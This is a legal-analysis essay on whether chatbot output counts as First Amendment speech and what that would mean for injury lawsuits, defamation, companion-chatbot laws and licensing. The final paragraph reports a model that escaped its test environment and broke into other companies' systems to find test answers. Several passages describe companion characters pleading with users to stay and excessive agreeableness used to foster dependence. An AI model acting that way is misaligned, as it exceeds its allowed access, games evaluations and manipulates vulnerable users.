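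Austin and Levy (2025), two California lawyers writing in the *Stanford Law Review*, focus on unpredictability. Under their "speech certainty" test, as Columbia Journalism Review describes it, something is speech only if the speaker "knows what he said when he said it". They argue that no output can pass if it comes from a system trained by gradient descent, the standard method in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. They warn that protecting such output would be a "radical departure from centuries of First Amendment jurisprudence".

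Their test would exclude far more than chatbots, since companies train many other systems by gradient descent, including ones that rank posts. It also doesn't account for people who use unpredictability to express something. Salib imagines a performance artist who, for a month, says only what a language model tells her through an earpiece, as a comment on technology's control over humanity. If she projected the model's words onto a gallery wall without reading them first, she would fail the certainty test but still make her point. She would make that point through the performance, though, which would not make each sentence her own.

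*Of Slop and Swarms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a harder case. An inventor tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI", and the system chooses the targets, writes thousands of attack messages and posts them. The inventor has a political purpose for all the messages but has not seen any of them. Neither the rootworm example nor the comparison with a newspaper settles whose speech the messages are.

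Salib's argument that outputs are not the user's speech is simpler. In his example, Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's haiku mentions cream, which the traditional recipe does not include. The mistake is Betty's, because Amber only asked for the poem. Salib thinks a person who prompts a chatbot is in Amber's position. He accepts that the words become the user's speech once she adopts them, for instance by posting a slogan the chatbot wrote. A ban on generating the slogan would leave her with nothing to adopt, but Salib compares this to punishing a leak, which deprives a newspaper of a story without regulating what it prints.

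### What companies say about their own models

Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, argue that companies are inconsistent about chatbot output, calling it speech when a state or a plaintiff wants to hold them to account and blaming the machine or the user when it causes harm. They write that Google spent two decades telling American courts that its search results were its own opinion. But when a Minnesota company sued it for defamation over an AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, Google said that the system merely summarized the web.

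Two of Stanger and Schneier's other examples fit the charge less well. They begin with *Garcia*, where Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive speech. That argument is compatible with saying that a machine composed the words. They write that Conway did not accept this argument, but don't mention that she left the question open.

The other example is Air Canada, which they say told a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. But "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's description of what the airline was suggesting "in effect". The airline also wasn't claiming free-speech protection for the chatbot's words.

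Even if a company did contradict itself, it could still be right about the law. American courts let defendants plead inconsistent defenses, and a newspaper can invoke the First Amendment for an article while denying that it was at fault for an error. Inconsistency matters more as evidence, because if a company says that nobody could have foreseen a reply, it is harder to believe that the reply carried out the company's editorial judgment. The users' right to receive speech, however, does not depend on what the company has said.

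Stanger and Schneier also argue on principle that the First Amendment presumes a speaker who can be "persuaded, shamed, jailed". This would explain why a machine has no rights, but not why readers have a protected interest in books by dead authors, who cannot be shamed or jailed either.

### No coverage, or only a listener's right

Some opponents of protection argue that the First Amendment does not cover chatbot output at all, so users have no claim either. Others argue only that the company has no right as a speaker, and accept that users have a right to listen.

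Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik take the stronger view in *AI Outputs and the Limited Reach of the First Amendment* (Washburn Law Journal, 2024). In an earlier version, which Salib quotes, they argued that models merely produce text that statistically resembles their training data. Because this involves no "ideas, thoughts, views or other creative elements", they considered the First Amendment "beside the point". They also warn that protection would probably prevent courts from treating AI as a product or imposing liability for harmful outputs, and could let companies collect personal data freely.

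Salib, who also wants room for regulation, finds this reasoning unconvincing. Protesters who chant a familiar slogan add nothing creative, but they are still speaking. Models also do more than repeat their training data, since they solve problems that were not in it. If Manheim and Atik mean that models lack consciousness, he thinks nobody can be confident of that. His objection is strong, because a reader can learn an idea from a chatbot's answer regardless of what happened inside the model. The warning about liability is also too broad, since courts award damages for some speech that the First Amendment covers, such as defamation.

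Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reach nearly the same conclusion for different reasons. They argue that models have no intention to communicate, that "virtually none" of the output of large general models is protected speech, and that users have at most a weak right to receive it. They make an exception where a developer directs the model to produce a particular output, but say that an insignificant filter doesn't qualify. Their strongest argument is that no binding American case protects anything made without significant, intentional human involvement. The lack of such a case proves little, though, because courts have rarely had occasion to decide the question.

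The strong view also creates a practical problem, because someone would have to determine which words are human. In *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (2026), Becca Branum, who works on free expression at CDT, imagines a state that requires labels on machine-made election messages but exempts identical ones that a person wrote or adopted. In her example, a campaign volunteer told an automated agent weeks ago to promote a candidate, and the agent now writes its own posts. Software cannot reliably tell whether a person wrote or adopted them, and a credential showing that a real person owns the account does not show who wrote the text. Branum fears that governments would make people identify themselves before they post, although the Supreme Court has protected anonymous leaflets. She accepts that a court can determine authorship in a single lawsuit, so her objection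 has little force in a case like *Garcia*, where everyone knew which messages came from the chatbot.

The narrower view avoids much of this trouble. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) want the government to be able to block dangerous models, but they conclude that the First Amendment probably protects what people use a model to create, though not the model as a speaker. Salib accepts that users have a right to listen but argues that this right is weak when the speaker has no rights. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused to admit a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. The professors had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but the Supreme Court did not apply strict scrutiny. On Salib's reading, the government needed only a "legitimate and bona fide" reason to exclude him.

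Sunstein thinks the Court was lenient toward the government in *Mandel* because it was an immigration case. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the Court strongly protected a foreign union organizer facing deportation. But the organizer had free-speech rights because he already lived in the United States. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California stop reporters from interviewing prisoners of their choice. In a footnote, he sets *Lamont* aside as a case about forcing dissidents to reveal themselves.

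Salib shows that listeners' claims do not always get strict scrutiny, but his cases differ from a ban on chatbot answers because the professors could still read Mandel's books and the prisoners could still write letters. In *Lamont*, the government held back the text itself, as a law against a chatbot's answer would. *Mandel* is also an uncomfortable precedent, because the Court upheld a law that singled out people for advocating communism. Salib points out that safety rules would be far less political. But if his test applied to all chatbot output, a state that banned answers defending communism would only have to persuade a court that it had a legitimate and genuine reason.

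In *Garcia*, Salib's view would probably have led to the same result as no First Amendment coverage. The company could have invoked its users' right to listen, but protecting children from harm would almost certainly have justified overriding that right.

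## What protection would change for lawsuits, statutes and safety rules

If courts held that the First Amendment covers chatbot outputs, most suits over a chatbot's words would become much harder to win. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) expects that protection would defeat most injury claims, including negligence claims, unless the plaintiff could prove incitement. Such a ruling would affect many lawsuits. Writing for FIRE in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tone (2026) cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

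### When words lead to liability

The best precedent for AI companies is the California Court of Appeal's *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988). A 19-year-old died by suicide after an evening of listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records, and his family sued the singer and the record company. The judges held that the First Amendment barred damages unless the music was incitement. They found neither the intent nor the likelihood that incitement requires, because the lyrics contained no command to do anything at a particular time and reasonable people do not take lyrics literally. They also held that the defendants had owed the young man no duty of care, so the negligence claim would have failed even without the First Amendment.

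This reasoning only partly applies to chatbots. The family argued that Osbourne had a special relationship with his fans because he sang to them as "you", but everyone who bought the record heard the same words. A companion chatbot answers one person, and its reply may depend on what he has just written about wanting to die, so he has more reason than Osbourne's listeners did to take the words literally.

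The Sixth Circuit's *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* (1990) helps companies less than Tone's account suggests. A mother blamed Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide, and the trial judge ruled against her on First Amendment grounds. The appeals court saw "no need to reach the constitutional issue" and instead ruled for the game's maker under Kentucky negligence law. The game's booklets did not mention suicide, and the court reasoned that if the boy's mother had not foreseen his death, the company had no reason to foresee it. An AI company may know much more than the game's maker did. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages to ChatGPT and that the company did nothing.

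Publishers have also won lawsuits over inaccurate information. Tone describes two mushroom collectors who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. In their case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. An AI company could cite *Winter* in defending against claims like that of the Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a pulmonary embolism.

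In two well-known cases, however, the First Amendment did not protect people whose words had contributed to a death. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that the killer had followed. The judges held that detailed instructions for murder were more than abstract advocacy. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts treated Michelle Carter's words as part of the crime and upheld her manslaughter conviction. At seventeen, she had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself and urged him on when he hesitated.

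Both cases depended on what a person knew or intended. The publisher of *Hit Man* had conceded, for the appeal, that it meant to help criminals, and Carter knew what her boyfriend was about to do. A chatbot can produce similar words even if no one at the company has read the conversation. Tone adds that the Supreme Court rejected an aiding-and-abetting suit against Twitter over terrorists' use of its site because the families complained mainly of "passive nonfeasance", or failure to act. Proof that a company ignored repeated warnings would help a plaintiff show that the harm was foreseeable, but it would not show that anyone intended it.

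### Defamation and *Walters v. OpenAI*

Defamation law already shows how courts might hold AI companies liable for covered speech. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. *The Listener's First Amendment* sets out the three grounds on which Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company in May 2025: the statement had no defamatory meaning in context, Walters could prove neither negligence nor actual malice, and he could not recover damages. Actual malice, which the First Amendment requires public figures such as Walters to prove, means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding the possibility.

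Cason applied the rules that protect newspapers without deciding whether ChatGPT's output was speech. Other plaintiffs could still win under those rules. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh explains that a company could be liable if it knows that its program is communicating particular defamatory falsehoods. A private person could recover for proven harm if the company was merely negligent.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false information in an AI Overview. According to *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Navaroli, 2026), the court described the text as the result of an algorithm and not the expression of anyone's conviction. The First Amendment does not apply in Germany, so the ruling has no direct bearing on American cases.

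### A duty of care as the middle ground

Some scholars and advocates accept that the First Amendment covers at least some chatbot output but deny that this should end every suit. In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, Jane Bambauer, who teaches both First Amendment and tort law, criticizes Judge Conway for doubting that the output was speech. She finds it hard to imagine anything more expressive than words written in answer to a person's own questions. According to Jotwell, she has "little doubt" about coverage but denies that it creates absolute immunity.

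*Negligent AI Speech* argues that negligence suits should depend mainly on duty, the legal obligation to take reasonable care. Without a duty, a claim fails early even if the plaintiff could prove carelessness and harm. The article starts from the presumption, quoted by James, that courts should treat AI output like Google search results or mass media, whose makers rarely owe their audience a duty. But an introduction to the article in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* warns that the old rules may prove too broad, too narrow or both, depending on the analogies courts choose.

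The choice of analogy could easily decide a case. A psychiatrist owes patients a duty of care, but a stranger who gives bad advice usually does not. Tone prefers the comparison to a stranger and cites *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), in which a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, and the visitor drowned. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court found no duty because an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties" can decide for himself. That is a poor reason to deny a duty to a fourteen-year-old, or to an adult whose messages show that he is losing touch with reality.

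At a September 2026 panel transcribed by NetCaucus (2026), Kate Ruane of CDT and Megan Iorio of EPIC took intermediate positions. Ruane said users have significant First Amendment interests but that the First Amendment "has never been absolute". She wanted courts to work out who is responsible for a harmful answer, since one company may build the model, another offer it to the public and a third supply the safety system. Iorio thought the greatest danger was government control over the viewpoints people see. But she also thought that many things developers do to create chatbots are not expressive, and that the difficulty is finding out which ones are.

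### Where design ends and content begins

Suppose a fourteen-year-old talks to a companion chatbot for months. The app never checks his age, its characters plead with him to stay whenever he tries to log off, and one of them encourages him to hurt himself. His parents sue over all three.

| What the parents challenge | Their position | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| The missing age check | Design, so no First Amendment test | Content, because the harm came from what the boy read, so strict scrutiny |
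| The pleas to stay | Design that creates dependence, so no First Amendment test | Editorial control over a character's manner, so strict scrutiny |
| The reply about self-harm | Not speech, so no First Amendment test, or else speech within an exception | Content, so strict scrutiny unless the reply is incitement |

Lyons would side with the company in a suit like Garcia's. He argues that her claims were content-based, whatever their label, because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. A court reasoned similarly when a family sued Netflix over a girl's suicide. The family said its complaint concerned the algorithm that recommended *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager's suicide, to vulnerable children. Tone quotes the court's answer: "Without the content, there would be no claim."

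That test goes too far for chatbots. Almost any injury from a product that mainly produces words will involve words, so hardly any design claim could survive it. A more useful test is what the company would have had to change. An age check would have kept the boy out without affecting what the characters said to adults, which supports treating the missing check as a design claim, as Conway did. Bambauer considers that part of the order correct, and even Lyons expects a content-neutral age-verification law to face only intermediate scrutiny.

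The pleas to stay are harder to classify because the company can't remove them without changing what its characters say. If the app had used a reward for daily visits, the company could have removed it and left the conversation unchanged. At the NetCaucus panel, Barthold, who now works for NetChoice, called a developer's decision about how agreeable a model should be "an expressive decision". State attorneys general suing OpenAI treat excessive agreeableness as a way to manipulate users and make them dependent.

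A judge could also apply intermediate scrutiny. Lyons mentions *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a case about software that defeated DVD copy protection. The judges accepted that code is speech but applied intermediate scrutiny because the law regulated what the program did. A court might reason the same way about the pleas if evidence showed the company had adopted them to lengthen sessions, whatever the characters were discussing.

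If the First Amendment covers chatbot output, the reply about self-harm counts as content. Volokh, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), does not want juries deciding whether *Romeo and Juliet* portrays suicide too favorably. The law professor Mary Anne Franks replies in the same article that some speech is unprotected and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. But the parents would struggle to prove incitement, because probably nobody at the company intended their son to die. They would do better to argue that protecting a child whom the company knew to be in danger is a compelling interest, and that liability limited to such cases is narrowly tailored.

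### The defense since *Garcia*

No American court appears to have directly decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. Navaroli wrote in July 2026 that courts had not given definitive guidance, and the main cases since then either depended on other questions or were still at an early stage.

The largest group of injury suits is in San Francisco, where Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. *The Listener's First Amendment* reports that the state courts have coordinated roughly a dozen wrongful-death and product-liability cases against the company since February 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported four more suits on October 14, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to join the coordinated cases. Calvert writes that OpenAI, in its answer to the Raines, disputes the cause of Adam's death and says ChatGPT directed him to crisis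 lines or trusted people more than 100 times. If a jury accepted that defense, OpenAI could win without a ruling on the First Amendment.

The speech question is more prominent in a federal suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026, the widow answered that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor, Reese Gourley, had filed another suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). *Rice* could matter here if the plaintiffs can show that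 ChatGPT gave the gunman specific help, though they would still have to address OpenAI's lack of intent.

Besides its suit over California's training-data law, xAI has used the First Amendment to challenge a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to a picture of a person. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it was an overbroad, content-based restriction. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that Judge Donovan Frank refused an injunction on September 4, mainly because the company had waited about three months after the law passed to sue. He also found no irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, so his refusal is not evidence that the ban is constitutional. He called the constitutional issues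 "complex", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI appealed.

Other plaintiffs rely on claims that largely avoid the issue. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, chiefly alleging that it falsely told customers its products were safe. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, so the states could win on that claim even if ChatGPT's answers were fully protected. They would still have to prove that the products were unsafe, and much of their evidence consists of those answers.

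### Laws for companion chatbots

First Amendment coverage would matter most for laws that limit what a chatbot may write. In October 2025 California passed a law that requires chatbot operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit sexually explicit content shown to minors, Bloomberg Government reported. Both requirements depend on subject matter, so they would probably face strict scrutiny if the First Amendment covers chatbot output. Lyons expects courts to strike down most restrictions on self-harm messages.

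Some of these rules could still survive. Since 1968, the Supreme Court has allowed states to keep sexual material from minors if it is obscene for them, even if adults may buy it. In *Brown* it refused to extend that exception to violence, and a court might also refuse to extend it to conversations about suicide. But states have a stronger interest in preventing a child's suicide than in preventing the speculative harm from violent games that California relied on in *Brown*. Requiring operators to offer crisis help also burdens less speech than banning the subject.

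Age checks have better prospects. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. But that ruling depended on the states' power to keep such material from minors. If the First Amendment covers chatbot conversations, a law that shut minors out of all companion chatbots would also cut them off from conversations they have a right to receive, such as those about homework, politics or religion.

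The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems. It would settle whether a chatbot is a product under that law, but no statute can take away a First Amendment defense.

### Disclosure, dangerous instructions and licensing

The legality of disclosure rules depends less on whether chatbot output is protected speech. When a state makes a developer publish its training data sources or safety tests, it requires people at the company to speak, and they have First Amendment rights under any theory. Lyons expects transparency rules to face intermediate scrutiny. Courts are often more lenient when a business must disclose plain facts about what it sells, so a required notice that the user is talking to a machine should be relatively safe from being struck down. A requirement to publish opinions, such as the company's view of which political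 answers are biased, would be more vulnerable.

A law barring chatbots from giving users instructions for a biological weapon restricts content, however good the reason for it. Salib warns that treating AI outputs as protected speech could have dire consequences for safety legislation. Under his approach, such a law would need little justification. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have a compelling interest but would also have to show that the law did not block answers about ordinary biology. In 2010 the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and still upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups. That ban covered only people who knowingly helped such groups, whereas a chatbot law would cover answers that no person had chosen to give.

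Licensing also raises the problem of prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before anyone has heard it, which courts view with special suspicion. Barthold told the NetCaucus panel that a state may not get around a newspaper's rights by taxing its ink and paper, and he could make the same argument about a license to train a model. The strength of that argument would depend on the license's conditions. If the First Amendment covers outputs, a license that a developer could lose because of its model's political answers would face strict scrutiny. There would be a good argument for applying intermediate scrutiny, or no First Amendment test at all, to a license that required secure storage of the model or tests of whether it can break into computers.

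In September 2026, Florida's attorney general requested an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing models, a more drastic measure than requiring a license (Bonifacic, 2026). If the First Amendment covers chatbot outputs, OpenAI could argue that such an order would suppress lawful answers along with dangerous ones. Otherwise, the order would be more like one that halts production of a hazardous machine.

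Rules about what AI systems do, rather than what they write for people to read, should be valid whether or not chatbot outputs are protected speech. Tone cites an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into other companies' systems to find the answers to the test. He thinks existing tort law can deal with such damage. A person who breaks into someone else's computer by typing commands has no free-speech defense, and a company whose model does the same should not have one either.
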